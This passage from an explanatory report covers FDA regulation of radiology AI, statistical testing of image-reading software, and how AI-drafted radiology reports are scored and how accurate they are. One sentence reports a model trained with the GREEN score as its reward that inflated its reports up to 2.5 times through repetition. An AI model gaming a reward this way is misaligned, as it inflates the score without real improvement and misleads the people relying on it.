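The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a professional society with over 52,000 members, opposed the exemption outright. RSNA (2026) accepted that the petition described real problems but rejected its central assumption, that a company with one good product can be trusted with the next. Software that works on mammograms may not work on lung nodules, because the patients, the physics of the images and the typical artefacts differ. The society also pointed out that AI failures in radiology, unlike a broken scanner, can go unnoticed because a missed finding looks like a normal result.

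The American College of Radiology reported its members' worries about the petition but did not ask the FDA to refuse it. Instead, it listed changes that the agency should make if it granted the petition. Several of these would limit which later devices could benefit from an earlier clearance. The college wanted the earlier clearance to be for the same device type and a related clinical use, so a detector for chest X-rays could not count towards one for chest CT, but experience with chest CT could count towards a detector for abdominal CT.

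It also proposed that a clearance for a narrow, task-specific network should not exempt a product that uses a general-purpose foundation model, unless the new product does a similarly specific task. On that reasoning, DeepHealth's detector might qualify for an exemption, but report-drafting software that used the same foundation model would not.

Some of the college's concerns were practical. Manufacturers might seek an easy first clearance just to qualify for the exemption, or list a product under the wrong code. If many products arrived at once, the FDA might not be able to correct problems in time. Hospitals would have to check more of the software themselves, and small practices receive no payment for that work and often lack the staff. The public would also lose the 510(k) summaries, the main public source of information about how these products perform.

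### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, less than three weeks before the deadline. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency gave public-interest and legal reasons. When deciding whether to exempt a device type, the FDA generally considers whether it has a history of false claims or inherent risks, whether the features it needs to work safely are well established, whether users would notice a harmful change before it did damage, and whether changes might move the device into another class.

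The main dispute was over what an earlier clearance proves. In a letter quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA said that a company may hold a clearance without being proficient in the processes used to develop the product. Even a proficient company would need different clinical expertise, data and reference standards for a new condition. As evidence, the agency reported that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) that it eventually cleared under one CAD product code. It did so in each case at least partly because of problems with performance testing or results, and many of the manufacturers already had a CAD authorisation.

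The FDA also rejected the idea that CADe and CADx clearances are interchangeable. The two types of device need different evaluations because a CADe device has to find something on an image, while a CADx device might only score a finding that the user has already identified.

The FDA's argument about human review matters most for report drafting. Harrison.ai had said that radiologists would readily detect changes that made a product less safe, because they see the images. The FDA replied that the correct answer is often unknown when the radiologist reads the image. On a screening mammogram, for example, she may not be able to tell a correct mark from a false alarm without a biopsy, so in such cases she cannot serve as the safeguard against a fault in the software.

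Finally, manufacturers would have judged the risk of their own products and designed monitoring plans to match, and the FDA would have had no way to evaluate each plan. The agency suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans and discuss new products with it before submitting them.

Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the holds, arguing that if every submission runs into trouble, the evidence requirements themselves may be wrong. Both readings are possible. A hold means the FDA has paused its review to ask for more information, and these products all eventually reached the market. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of them would have been unsafe without review. But it does undermine the petition's basis, that a manufacturer learns from one clearance how to prepare the next submission.

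Harrison.ai's complaint about change control plans is stronger. These plans cover future changes within a product's authorised use, so they may help a manufacturer improve a detector but are unlikely to let it turn the detector into software that drafts reports. The company also asked the FDA to record how often manufacturers remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. Nobody tracks this systematically, so it is hard to say how much the current process harms patients.

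### Where report drafters stand

Three companies have announced breakthrough designations for drafters that read chest X-rays or other radiology images:

| Drafter | Announced | What is known about the designation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | March 2026 | Covers several critical conditions on chest X-rays |
| Aidoc First Read | June 2026 | Covers four life-threatening findings, although the product analyses chest X-rays more broadly |
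| Harrison.ai's drafter | November 2026 | Covers software that also uses earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history |

The programme is for devices that may offer better diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. A company with a designated device gets priority review, more regular contact with the FDA and, where appropriate, more flexible trial design. Blankemeier told Palmer that this lets each development cycle take weeks instead of months.

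The FDA grants a Breakthrough Device designation before it has the evidence it needs to decide on authorisation. All three companies describe their drafters as investigational. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* reports that 16% of designated devices have been authorised. The eventual share should be higher, because that figure includes devices designated too recently to have finished the process, but a designation is still weak evidence that a product will reach the market.

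Researchers can already use these drafters on patients' images. Palmer reported in June that Radiology Partners practices and Aidoc customers were using them in studies approved by institutional review boards, the committees that protect research participants. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital system in Connecticut, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

No software that drafts reports on whole chest radiographs appears to have received US authorisation by early December 2026. However, on 28 July the FDA cleared a much narrower drafting tool, SMART-B, which analyses breast ultrasound images, according to Innolitics' *See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (SMART-B)* (2026). It is made by See-Mode, a subsidiary of DeepHealth, which sells it as DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound. Healthcare Dive reported that the software locates suspicious lesions, describes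 features such as their shape and margin, and generates a report with findings and impressions. The radiologist keeps control of the final assessment.

SMART-B reached the market through an ordinary 510(k) as combined detection and diagnosis software, the device type closest to software that drafts chest imaging reports. It fits that type because its task is narrow: it deals with one organ and one kind of abnormality. RT Medical, the Brazilian imaging software company behind it, says the software classifies findings using BI-RADS, a standard vocabulary for breast imaging. A manufacturer can test whether software has chosen the right term for a lesion's margin much as it tests any other classification. The clearance shows that the FDA does not object to written reports as such, but it offers little help to a company whose software can write almost any sentence about a chest.

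Some practices may be able to use a broad drafter before any company gets one authorised. Since June 2026 HOPPR has sold Presto, a tool that puts a draft report into the radiologist's usual template. The findings come from AI models that the practice selects, which can include open-source or internally developed vision-language models, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). If a practice connects a general image-reading model to Presto, the combination could do much the same work as First Read, and it is unclear which party would count as the manufacturer of a device.

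Mosaic Clinical Technologies, Cognita's parent company, has petitioned the FDA to clarify when a vision-language model is a finished device and when it is only a component, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*. Mosaic argues that a model designed, trained and marketed for diagnostic image analysis is a device even if the customer adjusts it before use. It has a commercial interest in that answer, since Cognita is going through FDA review and would otherwise compete with models that have not been reviewed. The argument is still good when a developer advertises its model for diagnosis, because US law defines a device by its intended use. It is weaker for a general model that a hospital adapts for radiology on its own initiative.

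## How is image-reading software tested before it is sold?

Manufacturers usually test image-reading software on stored images from past patients. They run the software alone, and for many products they also compare radiologists' readings with and without it. Few products go through a trial on new patients before sale.

The legal requirements depend on the device type. For detection software, the special controls in FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) require results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". The manufacturer must test enough patients from important groups to estimate performance in each. The device's labelling must summarise the results and describe situations in which the software may fail. For diagnosis software, the special controls in 21 CFR 892.2060 also require evidence that readers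 do better with the device.

Two FDA guidance documents, neither of them binding, add detail. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers studies of radiologists using detection software. The other, issued in January 2025 and still a draft, covers AI-enabled devices in general. The agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

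### Choosing patients and sites

Suppose a company wants to sell software that marks pneumothorax on chest radiographs from emergency departments. It needs test images from patients like those the software will be used on. The FDA considers it acceptable to use consecutive eligible patients from each hospital, so that the company cannot pick easy cases.

In draft guidance, the FDA says that data from a single site is generally not enough and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A large academic hospital and a community hospital would be a better pair than two academic hospitals. A company can include foreign images if it explains how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the US, but the agency may want a higher proportion of US data for AI than for other devices.

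The test sites should also generally differ from the sites that supplied the training images, because a model can learn to recognise features of a site instead of signs of disease. If most of the training images with a pneumothorax came from one hospital's portable scanner, the model may have learned to recognise that scanner. It would then score well in a test at the same hospital but worse in a test elsewhere.

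Testing at new hospitals does not reveal every shortcut a model has learned. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on a radiograph. A model that has learned to detect the tube would do well at any hospital whose test images include treated patients, but fail on the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. To reveal this failure, the company would have to report results separately for patients without a drain.

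A test set of consecutive patients also contains few people with the disease. If 2% of the radiographs show a pneumothorax, 1,000 patients will provide about 20 examples. Companies therefore often enrich the test set with extra positive cases. The FDA accepts this, as well as adding difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them. In studies with radiologists, however, the radiologists may notice that disease is unusually common in an enriched set and change how they read.

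### Keeping test data apart from training data

If developers can see which test images the software gets wrong, they can adjust it until it gets them right, and its test score will no longer predict how well it performs on new patients. The FDA therefore asks companies to describe how they kept the test data out of development. AI engineers often call the data they use for tuning "validation" data, but the FDA does not use the word in that sense.

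A test set also loses value with repeated use, even if the developers never open the images. A company that tries ten versions of its software on the same 500 radiographs and submits the best one will probably overstate its accuracy, since that version may have scored best partly by chance. The FDA encourages fresh test cases for new or retrained algorithms. A company that wants to reuse some cases should draw them at random from a growing database, limit how often it uses each one, log every access and give developers only summary results.

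### Setting the reference standard

The reference standard for a test image can come from a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later scan, clinical follow-up or the judgement of a panel of clinicians. Each has weaknesses. For example, a CT scan taken soon after the radiograph would settle most doubts about a pneumothorax, but doctors order CT for only some patients. If the company tests its software only on those patients' images, the results may not apply to other patients. Statisticians call this problem verification bias.

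A panel of radiologists can label every image, but its members may all miss the same finding, such as a faint pneumothorax. The study then treats the patient as healthy and counts a correct mark by the software as a false alarm. The FDA asks companies to report how many clinicians set the standard, their qualifications, what information they had, how much they disagreed and how the company resolved disagreements. Panel members should not see the software's output or take part in the study as readers.

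### Fixing endpoints and examining subgroups

Before the study begins, the company should write down its main measure of performance (the primary endpoint), the result that would count as success, the number of cases and the statistical method. Otherwise it could calculate twenty measures and present whichever looked best. A company that plans to make several performance claims has to adjust its statistics for the extra chances of a lucky result.

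The company should also plan its subgroup analyses. The FDA's draft list includes sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, and equipment, such as scanner brand. The subgroups need to be large enough for a formal statistical test only if the company makes a specific claim about them.

A good average can hide poor results in one group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst possible case, in which every missed patient belongs to the same group:

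Lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84% in published studies, in which women made up 47% of patients. If all the missed cases were in women, the sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that made up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These calculations assume that each group's share of the patients with the disease equals its share of all patients. Such low values are unlikely, but an overall figure cannot rule them out.

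### Standalone tests and reader studies

In a standalone test, the company runs the software on the test images and compares its output with the reference standard. The company can do this quickly, even for thousands of images. But the result does not show whether the software helps radiologists. They may already find every pneumothorax that the software finds, or they may dismiss its correct marks.

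A reader study directly measures how the software affects clinicians' readings by comparing those made with and without it. According to the FDA's draft guidance, reader studies typically provide the main evidence for products that help clinicians make decisions from medical images. The usual design is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists each read the same set of cases.

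A crossover version might work as follows:

1. The company randomly divides 200 cases into groups A and B.
2. Each radiologist reads group A without the software and group B with it.
3. She waits at least four weeks, so that she forgets the images.
4. She then reads group A with the software and group B without it.
5. The company compares her two sets of readings with the reference standard.

In a sequential version, the radiologist reads each case alone and then immediately sees the software's marks. This design suits software sold as a second check, and it takes one session instead of two. However, the second look may help her even if the marks are useless. She may also read less carefully the first time because she knows help is coming, which would exaggerate the software's benefit.

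Five radiologists reading 200 cases produce 1,000 readings under each condition, but these are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A hard case is hard for all five, and a cautious radiologist is cautious on all 200. The uncertainty in the average benefit therefore has several parts, which a simplified formula shows:

Variance ≈ (variation between readers / number of readers) + (variation between cases / number of cases) + (remaining variation / number of readings)

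With five readers, adding thousands of cases shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. An analysis that ignored variation between readers would estimate only how those five radiologists would perform on new patients. A hospital wants to know how its own radiologists would perform, so the FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation in both readers and cases.

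*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) cites a study of chest radiographs in which strong readers stayed strong with AI assistance, but weak readers did not necessarily improve. A study that recruited only specialists from one clinic could therefore give a poor idea of the software's effect elsewhere. Even in a study with better recruitment, radiologists know that their readings will not affect any patient, and they may read differently as a result.

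### The area under the ROC curve

Many reader studies use the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve as their primary endpoint. Suppose each radiologist gives every image a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If the study counts scores above 20 as positive, sensitivity will be high and specificity low. Raising the threshold to 80 lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold.

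The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if two patients with pneumothorax score 90 and 40, and two without it score 60 and 10, there are four pairs of one patient with pneumothorax and one without. The patient with pneumothorax scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

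The AUC allows comparison without relying on a single threshold, but doctors treat patients according to yes-or-no decisions. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that some authorised products had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity. The FDA recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as secondary endpoints for similar reasons. Calculating the AUC also requires a score for each case, which a free-text report does not supply, so testing software that drafts reports requires other methods.

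### What 90% sensitivity means in an emergency department

Suppose the pneumothorax software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of emergency radiographs show a pneumothorax. Out of 10,000 patients:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the image | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Software does not mark it | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

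The positive predictive value is the share of marked patients who have the disease. Here it is 180/1,160, or about 16%, so roughly five marks in six are false alarms. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a test set enriched so that half the patients had a pneumothorax, the same software would have a positive predictive value of 90%. A buyer who relied on that figure would badly underestimate the number of false alarms. When a disease is this rare, specificity affects the predictive value more than sensitivity does. Raising specificity to 99% would increase the predictive value to 65%, while raising sensitivity to 99% would increase it only to 17%.

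A study needs many patients to estimate sensitivity precisely, because only those with the disease count towards it. A study of 1,000 consecutive patients would estimate sensitivity from about 20 people. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity, calculated by the Wilson method, for software that finds 90% of the positive cases.

| Positive cases | Found | 95% confidence interval | Consecutive patients needed at 2% prevalence |
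|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 2,500 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% | 25,000 |

With 20 positive cases, the company could not tell software that misses 5% of pneumothoraces from software that misses 25%. Quadrupling the number of positive cases roughly halves the width of the confidence interval. The main argument for enriching the test set with positive cases is that it makes collecting enough of them practical.

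Measuring sensitivity in a subgroup requires enough positive cases from that subgroup. Walston and colleagues calculated how many were needed in a tuberculosis study in which 10% of patients had the disease. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex, the study would have needed about 139 positive patients of each sex, or roughly 2,800 patients in total, but it had only 1,232. They judged that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets might be too small for this comparison.

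### What audits of authorised devices have found

Several research teams have used the FDA's published summaries to check how often manufacturers do such testing. Sivakumar and colleagues looked only at radiology devices. Windecker and colleagues covered all specialties, as did *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a review of 691 devices. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the data. The model's output matched that of human reviewers at least 82% of the time on the number of sites and on whether a study was prospective.

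All percentages in the table are shares of the devices reviewed. Here, a prospective study is one that enrols patients and then follows a set plan instead of using stored images.

| Audit | Devices reviewed | Prospective testing | Sites | Patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 | 5% | – | – |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 6% | – | Data by sex for 16%, by age for 13% |
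| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 8% | Locations given for 18% | Demographics given for 4.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | About 10% | Share with several sites rose from 20% to over 50% | – |

The audits all found that prospective testing is rare, and Li and colleagues found no increase in its share over time. Testing at several sites has become more common, which is an improvement, at least in what manufacturers disclose. Published research has similar gaps. Walston and colleagues found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products gave both results and patient numbers by sex, age, or race and ethnicity.

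Sivakumar and colleagues also found that only 8% of the radiology devices had been tested with a human operator. This may not conflict with the special controls that require better reader performance, because the most common product codes in their sample cover image management and processing. Software that sharpens an image or measures an organ doesn't need a reader study, so the share is probably higher among detection and diagnosis products.

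The public summaries are also incomplete. Windecker and colleagues could not determine the study design for half the devices that reported a clinical study. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out, but a hospital choosing between products has not seen it.

Trials registered in advance are even rarer. Lunde and colleagues linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to such a trial. They relied on trial numbers in the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that independent researchers started after a product went on sale.

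### The MASAI trial

The largest test of this kind in breast screening is MASAI, a randomised trial run by researchers at Lund University in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

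The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Finding more cancers at screening can be misleading, because some would never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate more directly measures what screening failed to prevent or find.

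| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, based on only 175 cancers among 106,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%.

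The sensitivity gain was statistically significant, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Together these results strongly support using AI this way in Swedish screening, but they are weaker evidence for countries where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because the trial did not compare AI with single reading.

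### Is testing on stored images enough?

The MASAI trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results almost five years later. A manufacturer might release several versions of its software in that time. A prospective study of a rare condition may also need an impractical number of patients. With stored images, a company can test its software on images from many scanners, include enough difficult cases, and show radiologists the same images with and without the software.

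The main worry is that the results won't hold at new hospitals. In the tuberculosis studies that Walston and colleagues list, sensitivity ranged from 71% to 96% among datasets with more than 100 positive patients. The studies differed in other ways besides location, such as which patients they enrolled, so the range does not measure the effect of changing hospitals. But it shows how little a buyer can learn from one dataset. Lunde and colleagues also cite a warning from outside imaging, where a sepsis prediction model in use at more than half of US hospitals missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

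Recall data are only weak evidence that better testing prevents recalls. Windecker and colleagues found reported clinical studies for 30% of recalled AI devices and 57% of those still available. But two-thirds of the recalled products combined software with a physical device, compared with about a quarter of the others, so many of the recalls may have had nothing to do with the accuracy of the AI.

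Poor performance at new sites is a reason to test the software at more sites, which a company can do with stored images, but it does not by itself justify prospective trials. For a detector that leaves the radiologist's work otherwise unchanged, a standalone test at several new hospitals and a well-run reader study seem like reasonable evidence for a first sale, provided that someone monitors the software afterwards.

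Tests on stored images are much less convincing when the software changes who reads an examination or how they read it. In the MASAI trial, AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist instead of two. A standalone test could not have shown how carefully that radiologist would read when a woman's care depended on it. Software that drafts reports also changes how radiologists work. A reader study can measure how often radiologists correct a draft under study conditions, but not whether they would still search the rest of the lung late in a busy emergency shift.

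## How can a machine-written report be tested?

The tests in the previous section suit software that performs one fixed task, such as detecting a pneumothorax on a radiograph. A draft report covers many findings in free text, so testers must first decide what counts as correct. They can score drafts automatically or ask radiologists to grade them. Automatic scoring takes less work but can miss dangerous errors, while radiologists often disagree about which errors are dangerous.

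### What free text adds to the problem

A detector looks for a fixed list of findings, but a drafted report can mention almost anything. Aidoc is designing First Read to cover more than 100 findings, as Reuter reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (2026). Even rare false alarms add up across that many findings. If a drafter had a specificity of 99% for each of 100 findings, and its errors were independent, about 63% of healthy patients (1 − 0.99^100) would get a draft with at least one false finding. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut that share to about 10%. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that drafters therefore have to be "highly specific" as well as sensitive.

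Testers also have to accept different wordings of the same fact while catching small changes that alter the meaning. "Right" instead of "left" gets the location of the pneumothorax wrong, "large" instead of "small" gets its severity wrong, and "no" reverses the finding. Errors in comparisons with earlier scans are harder to spot. If a draft calls the new 9-millimetre nodule "unchanged", the doctor may decide it needs no follow-up. Amy Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafters, told Palmer they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

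Because the text can vary between runs, a single test run shows only one of the reports a hospital might receive.

### Counting shared words

Researchers first borrowed scores from machine translation and text summarisation. BLEU and ROUGE compare a draft with a report that a radiologist wrote for the same image (the reference report) and measure how many words or short phrases the two share. Here is the emergency case again, with two possible drafts:

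- Reference report: "Small left apical pneumothorax. 9 mm nodule in the right lung. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal."
- Draft A: "Small left apical pneumothorax. The right lung is clear. No pleural effusion. Heart size normal."
- Draft B: "Tiny pneumothorax at the left apex. Right pulmonary nodule measuring 9 mm. Pleural spaces clear. Cardiac silhouette not enlarged."

Draft A omits the nodule. Draft B is complete and correct but uses different words. A simple overlap score is:

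Overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in draft + words in reference report)

Draft A has 15 words and shares 13 of them with the 17-word reference report, so it scores 26/32, or 0.81. Draft B has 19 words and shares 8, so it scores 16/36, or 0.44. The dangerous draft scores almost twice as high as the correct one. The gap is wider with ROUGE-L, which counts only shared words in the same order, because Draft A stays at 0.81 while Draft B falls to 0.22.

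A draft that copied the reference report but dropped the word "No" would have an overlap score of 0.97, although it would report a pleural effusion that isn't there. A high overlap score may mean that the drafting system has learned how a hospital's radiologists write, but it is poor evidence that the findings are right.

### Comparing findings instead of words

CheXbert is software that labels a report for common chest findings, so testers can compare a draft's labels with those of the reference report. In the example, the reference report has two abnormal findings, the pneumothorax and the nodule. Draft A contains one of them and Draft B contains both, so this method correctly ranks Draft B higher. However, the labels do not record side or size, so a draft that put the pneumothorax on the wrong side would lose no marks for the error. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) also point out in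 *GREEN* that CheXbert covers only 14 categories.

RadGraph extracts anatomy and observation terms, and the relations between them, such as the link between "pneumothorax" and "left", so naming the wrong side lowers the score. A harmless difference in wording can also lower it, and omitting a pneumothorax counts no more than omitting a trivial detail. In *RadMatch* (2026), Corbière, Machado and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Raidium, describe scores of this kind as brittle when a report contains negation or uncertainty.

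### Language models as graders

Ostmeier and colleagues built GREEN to list errors and judge their importance. They collected 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and had GPT-4, a general language model, count the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each pair. They then trained a smaller open model to do the same. It looks for six types of error: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the reference report does not contain, and a missing comparison. The score is:

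GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

Draft A matches three of the four findings but omits the nodule, so it scores 0.75. Draft B matches all four and scores 1.

GREEN ranks the drafts correctly, but its formula can give a long report a high score despite a serious omission. If both texts also contained ten matching normal statements, such as "no rib fracture", Draft A would score 13/14, or 0.93, with the nodule still missing. A draft that omitted the pneumothorax instead would get the same score, although that omission is more urgent. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) similarly objects to single overall scores because a serious error and a trivial one may lower the score by the same amount.

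The grader's instructions can also be flawed. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces a GREEN prompt that lists missing and false findings as errors but also contains the instruction to "evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports". Taken literally, that instruction would exclude both kinds of error. Developers can also exploit a score. Corbière and colleagues cite a project that used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

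Their own method, RadMatch, leaves a record that a radiologist can check:

1. A language model splits each report into single findings, including normal ones, and assigns each a level of urgency.
2. It matches the findings in the draft with those in the reference report.
3. Fixed rules and the language model grade the differences, and the software counts the significant errors.

Radiologists who audited this record for 60 examinations confirmed 94% of the errors that RadMatch had counted. Of the 100 errors that it had rated as significant, they agreed with the rating for only 75.

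### How well do automatic scores agree with radiologists?

Researchers usually use Kendall's tau to measure how closely a score's ranking of reports matches the radiologists' ranking. Tau is the share of report pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

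Ostmeier and colleagues compared several scores with the number of errors six radiologists counted in 200 chest reports. Agreement with the radiologists was 0.35 for BLEU, 0.56 for ROUGE-L and 0.63 for GREEN, while the radiologists' agreement with one another was 0.81. The paper gives both 0.47 and 0.57 for RadGraph. Counting the errors that the GREEN model listed, without applying GREEN's scoring formula, gave 0.79.

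That result overstates how well the automatic scores work. The 200 reports were existing reports from other patients rather than AI drafts, and their errors may be easier to recognise. Agreement was much lower on text from actual AI drafting systems, according to the figures from Corbière and colleagues. In the table, the 0.79 for the best earlier score is for GREEN's error count.

| What the radiologists graded | RadMatch | Best earlier score | Radiologists with one another |
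|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chest reports from other patients, all errors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 624 texts from three chest drafters, significant errors | 0.52 | Below 0.26 | – |
| 300 CT reports with planted errors, all errors | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| The same CT reports, significant errors | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

In *RadRef* (2026), four leading scores ranked 73% to 77% of report pairs in the same order as radiologists, excluding ties. Guessing would get 50%. That may be good enough for a developer checking whether a new version is better over thousands of reports, but it is far too low to decide whether a particular draft is safe or to convince a regulator that serious omissions are rare.

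### Asking radiologists to grade the drafts

Radiologists can look at the image and judge whether an error would change the patient's care, but they often disagree. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists sorted the same machine-written reports by risk and agreed on only 55% of them.

Radiologists disagree more about whether an error is significant than about whether it exists. Corbière and colleagues planted errors in the CT reports in the table, intending them to be significant, and two radiologists read each report without knowing what to look for. Of the errors they logged, the radiologists rated only 29% as significant. RadMatch matches human agreement on significant errors partly because that agreement is so low.

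A manufacturer can improve its results by choosing lenient graders. A study can limit this by defining serious errors in writing before it begins. For emergency chest imaging, the definition might cover any missed pneumothorax and any missed nodule large enough to need follow-up.

A radiologist's report is an imperfect reference standard, whoever grades the machine-written draft against it. If that report omits a nodule, a correct sentence about the nodule in the draft counts as a fabricated finding.

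### How accurate are current drafters?

Corbière and colleagues tested AI drafters against a minimal baseline, a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. On radiographs from a large US hospital dataset, the template produced 2.53 significant errors per report, and the best of ten drafters produced 2.08. CT drafters did worse, making significantly more errors than the template in 38 of 41 tests. One of them, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of the scans in one dataset, including most of those whose reference report described a prostate. Many of the drafters tested were research models, so commercial ones may do better.

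In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models on 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest radiograph and a CT scan on the same day, and used the CT to check individual findings. Three chest radiologists also graded the drafts and the original reports without knowing who or what had written them. The first column of results counts ratings of "unacceptable, clinically significant miss" on RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review scale.

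| Source of report | Serious misses | Nodules or masses found, of 112 | False nodules or masses, in 366 patients | Pneumothoraces found, of 9 | Clear language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 23 | 11 | 7 | 78% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 41 | 46 | 7 | 83% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 8 | 7 | 5 | 78% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 30 | 63 | 2 | 70% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 4 | 6 | 4 | 88% |

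Lingshu missed every pneumothorax and all but one of the nodules, but the graders found its language clearer than the radiologists'. A doctor who judged these drafts by how clearly they were written would therefore trust inaccurate ones.

AIRead, a commercial product, had fewer serious misses than the radiologists but reported about four times as many false nodules. Its hallucination rate of 0.3% does not include the false nodules, because Lim and colleagues counted only information that nobody could get from a single frontal image, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. A hospital that sees a low hallucination rate in a brochure should therefore ask how often the software reports findings that are not there.

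The comparison with radiologists needs some caution. One author is affiliated with AIRead's maker, residents wrote about three-quarters of the original reports, and a doctors' strike overloaded the senior radiologists who wrote the rest. CT also shows nodules invisible on a radiograph, which lowers the sensitivity of both AIRead and the radiologists. With only nine pneumothoraces, the 95% confidence interval for AIRead's sensitivity in detecting them runs from 40% to 97%.

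Other comparisons found a smaller gap between AI drafts and radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a study with 8,580 ratings. Graders accepted 70.5% of the AI drafts and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, and found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the drafts and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. In another study from the review, graders judged AI drafts at least as good as clinicians' reports in 78% of cases from one dataset but 56% from another.

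### The Northwestern study

These figures describe drafts that no radiologist had corrected. The largest study here of drafts in live use comes from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital US system that trained a drafter on its own data. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of 11,980 radiographs reported by the same radiologists, one from before they started using the drafter and one reported with its drafts.

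Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds (15.5%) with the drafter, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafter showed no change over the same period, which makes it less likely that something else caused the improvement. Half of the chest drafts needed changes equivalent to at least 31% of their words.

Colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists also issued later corrections at almost the same rate, 17 with drafts and 16 without. This is reassuring about large effects, but 400 reports in each group are too few to rule out a small rise in serious errors. Reliably detecting an increase from 2% to 3% would have required about 3,800 reports in each group.

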